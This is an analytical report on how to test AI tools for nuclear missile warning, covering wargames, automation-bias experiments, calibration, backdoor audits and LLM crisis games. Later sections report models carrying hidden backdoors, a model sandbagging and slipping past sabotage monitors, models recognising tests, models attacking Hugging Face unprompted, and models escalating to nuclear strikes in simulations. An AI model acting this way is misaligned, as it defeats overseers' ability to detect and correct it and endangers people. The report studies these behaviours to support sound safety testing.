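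The most likely route depends on whether information in the network passes through a few large hubs or through many small ones with plenty of alternative paths. It also depends on whether nuclear and conventional missions share the same equipment (entanglement).

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small hubs, many paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear and conventional missions share equipment | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
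| Nuclear missions have separate equipment | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a few hubs carry everything and serve only nuclear forces, an attacker knows what it is hitting and may expect to disable the whole system, which makes a first strike more tempting. If those hubs also serve conventional forces, an attack meant for a conventional war could blind the victim's nuclear command and look like the start of a nuclear attack. Spreading the work over many small hubs makes the attacker less certain of success, but it also complicates the network, so its users may not foresee how a fault will spread. Perrow made much the same point about interactive complexity.

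Schneider sees both benefits and risks in digital technology for early warning. Modern networks have so many different sensors that losing one matters less than it once did, and AI can help maintain a usable picture when some are missing. However, the data now flow through large processing centres, and an error in one could mislead every command post it serves, as happened with NORAD's computers in 1979.

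Schneider considers attacks on the data in these centres the most likely and most dangerous kind. They leave the equipment running but damage people's trust in it. Small changes to the data could lead operators who do not understand an algorithm to distrust all its output. This is a plausible account of algorithm aversion in a warning centre, but no experiment in the article tests the prediction.

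It also appears to conflict with the wargame, in which doubt made teams more careful, probably because people doubted different things in the two cases. The vulnerable teams doubted whether their own weapons would launch, and a leader with that doubt has less to gain from ordering a strike. For someone who doubts the warning data, the missing or suspect report might be the one that matters. That doubt could lead a crew to dismiss a real attack, or a frightened government to raise its alert level or delegate launch authority. Schneider expects accidents to become more likely in these conditions.

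Schneider is somewhat reassured by the record so far, which she thinks shows that people are very cautious about nuclear false alarms. She cites the 2023 wargame and historical cases. The historical cases support her, with the caveat that people caught the error in every one. The wargame is not good evidence on this point because no team in it had to judge whether a missile warning was true.

She advises governments to spread information over more hubs and keep manual methods available, so that a damaged network loses its abilities gradually. Both measures cost money and reduce efficiency. An exercise could help governments decide whether they are worthwhile by comparing crews with and without manual methods to fall back on.

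### Whether players behave like leaders

Conclusions from a wargame depend on how closely the players resemble the people they represent. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, defends wargames as a way to study AI in nuclear crises. Such crises are too rare and too secret to provide much data, and he argues that surveys and interviews do not make people face consequences for their choices. Experimental wargames have simpler rules than traditional ones such as Proud Prophet, so researchers can repeat them far more often and compare players with and without AI support. Rautenbach notes that a recent tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology was useful but not an experimental wargame.

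Some evidence suggests that games hold people's attention better than surveys. In Schneider and colleagues' check of whether people had understood the scenario, 97.5% of players in an online version answered correctly, compared with 73% of people who received the same material as a survey. Many players also wrote about a port in the disputed region that only their briefing booklets mentioned, so they were clearly reading carefully and thinking about the problem. Even careful players may choose differently from leaders in a real crisis, though, and there has been no real crisis of this kind to compare them with.

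Rautenbach wants games to be repeatable and to have players make consequential choices over several turns, but it is difficult to do both. Schneider and colleagues gave each team one move per scenario and no live opponent, because teams facing different opponents would soon have been playing different crises. This makes their 115 results easy to compare, but the players never faced the consequences of their decisions. Many did write plans for what they would do if Other State reacted in a certain way, which suggests that they were thinking beyond the single move.

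The wargame's data allow a rough test of whether experts play differently from non-experts. In the second scenario, teams with at least one nuclear expert ordered alerts almost exactly as often as teams without one (39 of 48, against 40 of 49). They used nuclear weapons more often (six teams against three), but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. These results give some support to using non-experts, who are much easier to recruit. The support is limited because a team counted as having an expert could have one expert and four non-experts.

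Differences between sites are another reason for caution. In Norway and Argentina, where most players were naval officers, all 17 teams ordered a nuclear alert in the second scenario, but only nine of the 16 online teams did. Part of the gap may come from playing online or from the conditions, since 12 of the 17 teams had an exploit, compared with eight of the 16 online. Still, the pattern suggests that a professional group can have habits that a mixed sample would hide. Warning crews have very specific training, so testers would need to include some of them before applying results from students or diplomats to a warning centre.

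One player reported that teammates "overruled and impeached" the head of state for pressing to use nuclear weapons. American advisers have no such power over a president, so a game in which a cabinet must write a joint plan may understate how much depends on one person's judgement.

Players also know that nobody will die, which might make them more willing than real leaders to use nuclear weapons, or they might hold back because researchers and colleagues are watching. The 9% rate of nuclear use is therefore almost no guide to how often real governments would use them. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. If playing a game makes every team somewhat bolder, it should affect teams with and without an exploit alike, so the difference between them would still be evidence of the exploit's effect.

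Rautenbach's argument is strongest for questions about strategy, such as whether a group of advisers becomes more aggressive when it has a new weapon or a new source of advice. It is weaker for questions such as whether a person notices that a screen is four minutes out of date. Researchers can test that with many short trials in a laboratory, or with the real equipment in a command-post exercise.

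A wargame could still show how a faulty AI affects a group's decisions once the players have received the faulty information. Rautenbach proposes comparing teams that have AI support with teams that don't, which would show whether the AI changes their decisions. To find out whether teams detect a fault, researchers would need a third set of teams with a working AI tool that gives wrong advice at a known point in the crisis.

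## Laboratory studies of people given faulty advice or false alarms

An experimenter can give hundreds of people the same short task, randomly make some of the advice wrong, and count how many people follow the wrong advice. The tasks are much simpler than judging a missile warning, but the counts give an error rate, which the published exercises and wargames do not.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

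The study that came closest to testing a military crew took place at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave 236 cadets an aircraft identification task in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university, so they resembled the cadets in age and education.

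Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. An adviser then gave an opinion, and they could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right. In some rounds no advice arrived.

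The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
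| Automation bias, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias, modelled for rounds with wrong AI advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often automation bias occurred. Kahn and colleagues appear to have divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. In the rounds with wrong advice, the only ones their statistical model covers, cadets followed the AI about one time in 12 and civilians nearly one time in five. The cadets' rate is uncertain because they made only 20 such errors, but the gap between the groups is too large to attribute to chance.

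The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. The researchers counted the rounds in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which seems to include people who had already given the right answer. Since cadets got 77% right during practice, such cases probably account for most of their 44% aversion figure. The figures therefore do not establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice. They also do not show that cadets were no better than civilians at accepting a correction.

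Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, although they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. This is open to some doubt because, in their own model, participants' background in AI, trust in AI and practice scores did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Cadets still did better after the researchers allowed for all three. If training helped, it may have done so by teaching careful decision-making rather than knowledge of AI.

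Other explanations are possible. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and they did so three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. A direct test would randomly assign some cadets to take the training before the task and others after it.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This description was useless for judging the advice, because the researchers chose right and wrong answers at random for tested and untested advisers alike. Kahn and colleagues see the extra switching as a sign of good calibration, and it is usually sensible to give more weight to a tested tool. But a crew could, like the cadets, rely on an uninformative label, such as a certificate that an earlier version of its AI model had earned.

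### The larger survey of 2022

The civilian results came from a larger experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) gave the task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The survey took place in 2022, when few people had used a modern chatbot, so its measurements of trust in AI are now mostly of historical interest.

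Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after advice. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. The players in BOUNDAR(ies) trusted human sources more, but they were discussing a national crisis and an AI system under attack, whereas these participants were judging the shape of a wing.

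In Horowitz and Kahn's best-known result, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

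The curve supports this account less strongly than the name "automation bias" suggests. It includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance on the AI, not error. Someone who switched 25% of the time could have made fewer mistakes than someone who switched 16% of the time. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants got both quiz questions on AI fully correct. People who had done badly in practice provide somewhat better evidence that knowledge helps. When an AI offered to correct their mistakes, accuracy was around 50% among those with little background in AI and nearly 70% among those with more.

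Many participants were also close to guessing. The average score in five practice rounds was 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have given 2.5. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the switching probably reflects justified self-doubt. Warning officers know their instruments far better than these participants knew aircraft. An exercise would need to measure how well officers do without the AI before anyone could call their use of it excessive.

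### False alarms in the cockpit and at sea

*Safety vs. Security* (2019) offers a comparison with people who already know their equipment. In its experiment, 30 pilots in a flight simulator faced attacks on three cockpit systems: one that warns of nearby ground, one that warns of other aircraft, and one that guides the plane down to the runway. Pilots eventually switched off the affected system in 38% of cases.

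Switching off a false collision alarm is understandable, but it also removes the warning of a real collision. It resembles a crew giving up on an AI monitor after repeated false alarms. Almost all the pilots said they would do the same in a real aircraft: 27 of 30 for the ground warning, all 30 for the collision warning and 28 for the landing guidance. However, they said this right after the flights and may have wanted to defend their actions. They also flew without a second crew member, which they considered one of the simulation's main limits.

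The West Point task could not measure omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not alert them to it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured these in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more events than participants who watched the gauges without one. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted them. This suggests that exercises for AI-supported warning should compare crews who have a faulty AI with crews who have none, because an AI could make detection worse even if it is right most of the time.

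Air-defence crews have made deadly errors both by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people, partly because of faults in the batteries' automated tracking and identification. The crews usually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification.

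The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim. The system's recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder signal, but sailors under stress reported a descending one with a military signal. They seem to have misread or misreported correct data, rather than considered a machine's judgement and rejected it. An exercise could distinguish between the two by recording what each person believed the screen showed as well as what they decided.

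These jobs all differ from nuclear warning. A pilot can often abandon a landing and try again, and an air-defence crew can often see an approaching aircraft on its own radar. A missile-warning crew may be unable to do either, and its report can lead to a far larger mistake.

### Minutes to decide as president

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt studied the other end of the warning chain, where a leader receives the warning. Their virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, is named after the card that carries the president's codes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security hosted the project. Between September and December 2021, the researchers ran the simulation with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals.

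A participant plays the president and soon learns of an incoming attack. ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’* describes the version a Guardian journalist tried, in which sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos. A voice reported this "with high confidence" and estimated that two million Americans would be affected. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide carrying the launch plans had been trained to say nothing. The president had to choose a response before the missiles could destroy the silos.

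Riles writes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when they had heard that the information was uncertain or that the alarm might be false. In the Guardian report, Kütt said that very few people chose not to respond, which suggests a larger share. The two accounts may describe different groups, or Kütt may have meant responses of any kind.

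Neither account gives the number of participants, so the two-thirds figure is hard to use. With 30 people, chance alone could move it by about 17 percentage points either way, and with 300 by about five. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews, but delayed their release until December 2025. Other researchers could use them to check the share in each group.

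Participants who launched may not have believed the warning. Weiner said in the Guardian report that people felt uncertain when deciding. Somebody who thought an attack only moderately likely might still launch for fear of losing the silos. Weiner also told Riles that people in a crisis fall back on familiar language and institutional habits, and protect military assets rather than human lives. Her explanation is plausible, and the prospect of losing the silos within minutes would encourage such behavior. Asking participants to estimate the probability of an attack just before they decided would have shown whether they launched because they believed the alarm or despite doubting it.

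In their description of a seminar for Princeton SGS, Weiner and Kütt concluded that the results call into question how far a president would meet basic expectations of rational decision-making. That conclusion is fair for one person with a few minutes to decide and no advice. The results are weaker evidence about the warning system, because the simulation begins after the earlier checks have failed to stop the warning. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed the false warnings of attack while still assessing the threat, before a president had to decide.

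Stanislav Petrov's reasoning in 1983 would also have failed in this scenario, because 299 missiles would have matched the large attack he expected. Exercises should therefore sometimes use false data that looks like the attack the crew has trained for.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Weiner later tested a change to the list of options that a president sees. In a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people declined to launch when the list explicitly included "don't launch". Without that option, some had picked the nuclear option with the fewest deaths. Weiner argues that they had never wanted to launch but did not think of rejecting the whole list. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* makes the stronger claim that most people choose some form of retaliation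 when the option is missing.

Telling a president about an option that he or she already has takes little effort and seems hard to object to. But it does not help anyone recognise a false alarm. It would presumably also make people less likely to launch during a real attack, so its value depends on whether a government wants its leader to launch on warning at all.

In a related study, psychologist Paul Slovic, former STRATCOM nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and their colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American troops. Some people who had rejected a strike killing 100,000 civilians accepted it when the options also included one that would kill two million, apparently because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

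An AI decision-support system could have the same influence when it lists options, even if everything on the list is true. Exercise staff who compare a faulty AI with a working one would therefore need to keep the options the same. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a longer list for the effect of the fault.

An experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt compared two-person crews with people working alone. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which they followed wrong advice, but not omission errors. The pairs were as likely as the individuals to make each kind of error, so a second person looking at the same automated display did not provide an independent check.

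This result makes the benefit that Kahn and colleagues infer from West Point more believable, but only for wrong advice. Someone who has learned to question an AI's alerts still has no prompt to check when it issues none. To catch a missile the AI has missed, a crew would need a reason to look at the raw feeds when nothing seems wrong, such as a scheduled check. In the 2019 study, 28 of 30 pilots thought simulator practice against such attacks would be valuable, but researchers would have to compare trained and untrained pilots to find out whether they were right.

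The design of the AI tool may also help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A tool that shows its reasoning, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants for missile threats, could therefore make a crew more confident but no more accurate.

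A forced delay would give people time to check, but a two-minute pause would use 13% of a 15-minute warning. The delay would be worthwhile only if crews used it to get new information, and they might reread the same summary instead.

### Why the rates vary

People can resist bad advice more easily when they can check it. The cadets could compare the AI's answer with a picture of the aircraft, while the president in the Nuclear Biscuit had to judge a spoken summary of what distant sensors had detected. Participants in the 2022 survey switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds, they seem to have had less time and one feature of the aircraft hidden from them, so the result does not show which of the two mattered.

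Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A long run of correct answers gives people little reason to keep checking. The AI adviser at West Point was wrong in about half of the rounds, and cadets had at most ten rounds to form a habit of relying on it. The 8.3% rate could therefore be too low for a crew whose AI has worked perfectly for two years. The pilots, by contrast, switched off their alarms because of repeated false warnings.

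An exercise that introduced an unfamiliar AI in the morning and made it fail that afternoon would recreate neither situation. Exercise staff could let the tool work correctly for several shifts before inserting the fault. They could also give some crews an early false alarm and measure whether those crews were slower to believe a later true one.

Skill seems to protect people somewhat. In the 2022 survey, participants who got every practice round right changed their answers on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The West Point model showed no clear effect of practice score on following wrong advice, but it was based on far fewer cases. For a warning crew, the relevant skill is probably reading raw sensor data, which officers could lose if the AI always did it for them.

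The studies also gave people only rough information about uncertainty. An adviser described as "still undergoing testing" kept that description in every round, whether the picture was clear or almost hidden. A warning tool that gave each alert its own confidence score could perform better if the scores were accurate, or worse if false alerts also got high scores.

### From single volunteers to a crew

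The 8.3% figure cannot be applied directly to a warning-centre crew, because neither the cadets nor the civilians worked in groups. Suppose three officers each had that chance of accepting a false AI alert, and the crew accepted an alert only if all three agreed. If they judged independently, the crew would accept about one false alert in 1,750. If the other two always followed the first officer, it would accept one in 12. Real crews probably fall somewhere in between. A European Leadership Network workshop (2026) used a prototype nuclear-crisis simulation with AI-assisted inputs to examine group dynamics, but it was a discussion exercise without controlled comparisons.

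The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course mark, whereas a warning officer works long shifts, knows that an error could kill millions of people, and may go a career without seeing a real attack. High stakes could make officers check more carefully, or stress could make them misread a screen, as it seems to have done on the Vincennes. A junior officer who doubts an alert may also say nothing once a general has accepted it.

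The West Point study's method should apply to crisis exercises better than the rates it measured. Participants answered once before they saw the advice and again afterwards, so the researchers could tell what the advice had changed. In the Chinese ship case, nobody knows what commanders would have concluded without the chatbot's report. An exercise could ask each officer privately for the probability of an attack before the AI's assessment appears, again after it, and once more after the crew has conferred. The answers would show whether the AI misled individuals, whether the group corrected them, or whether one confident officer misled the others. Answering would take time and might make officers more careful than usual, so some crews should face the same alert without the questions.

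## Tests of the AI component itself

Testers can run an AI tool on thousands of cases overnight, without a crew, and compare each output with a known answer. This can show how often an officer would receive a wrong output and whether anything on the screen would indicate the error, but not whether the officer would believe it. The method suits false data, model compromise and monitor failure. It covers communications loss only where a broken link leaves the tool with missing or old data.

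### Corrupted, missing and convincing data

A basic test uses recorded sensor data with known answers. Testers run the tool on the clean recording, then add noise, remove one feed, or substitute types of launch that were not in its training data. They measure how far accuracy falls each time and whether the tool's stated confidence falls with it.

A tool is well calibrated if about 90% of the alerts it scores at 90% turn out to be right. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time on clean data, with an average confidence of 95%, but only 70% of the time without its radar feed. If its average confidence also drops to about 70% when the feed is lost, the crew can see that something is wrong. If it stays at 93%, the score doesn't reveal the fault, and the crew is more likely to accept a bad alert.

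Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that models lost accuracy and became overconfident as test images grew more distorted, including models that had been well calibrated on clean images. Combining several separately trained models reduced the problem but did not remove it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 20 language models. It used questions from 20 datasets, many of which the models should have declined to answer because the questions lacked necessary information, contained a false premise or had no known answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which usually makes models better at hard problems, made them worse at declining by 24% on average. The test used written questions rather than radar tracks, and the models are now more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about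 a current warning tool. The result is still a good reason to test separately for missing data, because a high score on answerable questions would not have revealed the weakness.

Testers can also ask a tool the same question several times. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models this way. Each prompt asked for a recommended action in an invented nuclear crisis and was run five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

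If a warning tool classified the same track as a missile on one run and a satellite on the next, the disagreement would reveal uncertainty that a single answer hides. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of reliability, because five runs of one model share its mistakes. Gemini, the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

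None of these tests deals well with false data that are undamaged. The exercise attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 was correctly formatted. A well-calibrated AI model might have given it a high confidence score, which would have been reasonable given its inputs. Testers therefore need some clean but false tracks as well as damaged ones. A sensible pass mark for the clean tracks is whether the tool alerts the user when another sensor's data conflict with the track, which it can do only if it has access to that sensor.

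### Looking for a tampered model

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at finding model compromise. Someone who alters a model to mislead its owner has a strong reason to preserve its usual performance. Suppose the altered model gives a wrong answer in only 1 of every 10,000 situations. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen cases has about a 10% chance of including at least one of those situations, and a single wrong answer among 1,000 would look like a normal mistake.

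In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave well in one circumstance and badly in another, so tests run only in the first would have missed the bad behaviour. Standard safety training did not remove it, and one form of that training taught the models to hide it better.

The best-known detection study is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The fourth team could only question the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed to find the objective. The other three, which could also examine the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that determine its output), found it.

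An armed force that buys access to a model without these materials would be in the fourth team's position. The result may also slightly overstate the auditors' ability, because they knew there might be something to find. The study used only one altered model and no clean ones for comparison, so it could not show how often the same methods would wrongly flag a sound model. The work also took days, which a crew with 15 minutes would not have, so this kind of investigation belongs before the model enters service and after each update.

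*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a more automatic approach, a scanner for hidden behaviour in language models. It also needs access to the weights. A much simpler check compares a digital fingerprint of the installed model file with that of the approved one. A mismatch reliably reveals that the file changed after approval, but the check cannot detect tampering that happened before approval or affected the training data.

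Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this position with nuclear inspections. Inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They measured neutrons from the warheads, a physical test that experts on both sides could check. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, judge that no comparable test exists for AI. Methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to settle an argument between experts.

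A clean audit cannot prove that a model is sound, but exercise staff can use a model they know to be compromised and see whether the checks catch it. They should also include untouched models and count how many the checks wrongly flag.

### Blind, overloaded and dependent monitors

A monitor can fail even when its software is running normally. Three conditions can cause this, and each needs its own test. The evidence of a fault may never reach the monitor. The monitor may raise more alerts than people can examine. Or it may depend on the same inputs as the AI system it checks, which is the common-cause failure described earlier.

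Testing a monitor for blindness means inserting known faults and counting those it misses. The test should also record when each alarm sounds. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) evaluated alarms for failures in text produced by language models. For one model with 24 failures, a small program that read the model's internal activity detected all of them but gave early warning of only 46%. A crude rule based on output length also detected all 24 but gave early warning of none. A test that recorded only whether the alarms went off would give both a perfect score. In a warning centre, an alarm that sounds after the crew has passed on the AI's assessment would be too late to prevent the first mistake.

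An exercise will reveal reviewer overload only if it runs at realistic volumes. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of the AI's summaries and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. At 500 summaries a day, the ten flagged summaries take 100 minutes to check. If a crisis produces 500 summaries an hour, one reviewer gets 100 minutes of work every hour, and the backlog grows even though the monitor's accuracy has not changed. The constantly red intrusion alarm in the Government Accountability Office's 2018 report failed in much the same way.

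Testers can check whether the AI and its monitor fail together by corrupting a data feed they share. They can then repeat the run with the monitor connected to a separate feed. If the monitor catches the error only in the second run, its approval in the first was very little evidence that the AI's output was correct.

Developers of the most capable language models now report serious difficulty monitoring them. Many of these models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehavior. One expert told Fortune (2026) that these records had been among the only ways to work out what happened in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to.

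On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that this kind of monitoring was less effective than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

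OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitor. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That last figure is ambiguous, because a model could get fewer flags either by misbehaving less or by revealing less to the monitor. According to Forkast, a technology news site, OpenAI also found that monitors reading only Astra's actions worked better than they had with Sol, which makes it more plausible that the model misbehaved less.

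Monitoring actions works well for a programming assistant, which opens files and runs commands. A warning aid might only write a summary. That summary would then be both its only action and what the crew needs to check, and a monitor could judge it only by comparing it with sensor data from another source. No public source describes Astra being used in a warning centre. But a force that planned to monitor a language model by reading its reasoning would need to repeat its monitor tests whenever the model changed, because a newer model could be harder to monitor even if it were better in most respects.

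### Models that recognise a test

Some language models also recognise that they are being tested and write this in their reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting. The rate might be quite different in a missile-warning exercise.

Test results can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 41% of the test cases, testers will measure an error rate of 5.9%. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 1%. The rate in real use would be 10% in both cases, and adding more test cases of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

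A nuclear exercise is probably easy for the AI to recognise. It may contain invented countries, an unusually neat sequence of events, or an exercise label that staff have hidden from the players but left visible to the software. Removing these clues would make the exercise harder to recognise, but removing the label would weaken the protection against exercise data reaching live systems.

A control arm gives less protection here than it does with human players. If the model recognises the scenario in every run, comparing runs with and without a fault might still show how people respond to the fault, but not how often the model would produce it in service. Staff can avoid this problem in part of the exercise by inserting a fixed faulty output, because that part no longer measures the model's own behaviour.

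A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently, so testers should check for a difference before assuming one. They can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. This method depends on the chain of thought, so a model that writes less about its reasons could appear to recognise fewer tests. The decline in monitoring that OpenAI reports therefore also makes recognition harder to measure.

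A better check would be to run the tool on real incoming data for months without showing the crew its output, then compare its error rate with the one from the exercise. The real data would contain no attacks, so this comparison could test for false alarms but not missed warnings.

A September 2026 revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It asked readers to weigh such results alongside the findings on test recognition and the limits of monitoring. The same caution should apply to a crisis exercise in which a language model performs perfectly.

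The problem applies mainly to general-purpose language models. A small program that classifies radar tracks by speed and altitude cannot detect that it is being tested, although it may still perform better on clean test data than on real data.

### Crises played by language models

Most published tests that combine language models and nuclear weapons put the model in charge of a country. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the early reference point. It simulated eight fictional nations over 14 days, with the same model running every nation in a given game. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

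All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the game began without a conflict. Arms races were common, and nuclear use was rare. These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results, so their work is mainly useful today as a starting point for a method.

They had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed considerably on the broad response but differed on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Later summaries sometimes omit the "could be", which makes the result sound more uniform than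 it was.

Payne (2026, *AI Arms and Influence*) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play longer crises against one another. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions formed a 30-step ladder. Payne gave each step a number that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

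Payne reports the 95% figure for both nuclear signalling and nuclear use, though press accounts disagree on which it refers to. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 20 of 21 games (95%). Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, in 95% of games. The paper counts any step at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use.

The share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon could be below 95%, though it was clearly high. Two of the steps above 450 are threats against cities and final warnings, not strikes, and Payne reports that three times a side made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. The game also moved some choices up the ladder by accident.

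| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or above (strategic threat) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1,000 (strategic war) | 0% | 7% | 14%, both by accident |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

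The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result for missile warning, where time is always short. GPT-5.2 reached 450 on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. A test without time pressure would have made it look far more restrained. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the player was told that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

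The rules also rewarded escalation, because a side gained territory when it acted more aggressively than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. Payne found this alarming, and it may be, but a player who wants to win such a game has little reason to concede. Nobody has published results for human players under the same rules.

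### Later tests and the missing fault

No direct replication of Payne's tournament appears to have been published, but two studies from August 2026 are relevant. Jensen and colleagues, whose repeated prompts showed such low agreement, found far less nuclear use than Payne did. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the escalation scenarios, and nuclear threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

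The gap between 2% and 95% arises partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted games, in which one strike among dozens of choices was enough. Of about 650 choices in all, Payne lists 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, or roughly 4%. This leaves out the last turn of each game, but even if both sides had chosen 450 or above on every last turn, the share would be about 11%. The models in the tournament still look more aggressive, but the difference is much smaller than that between 2% and 95%.

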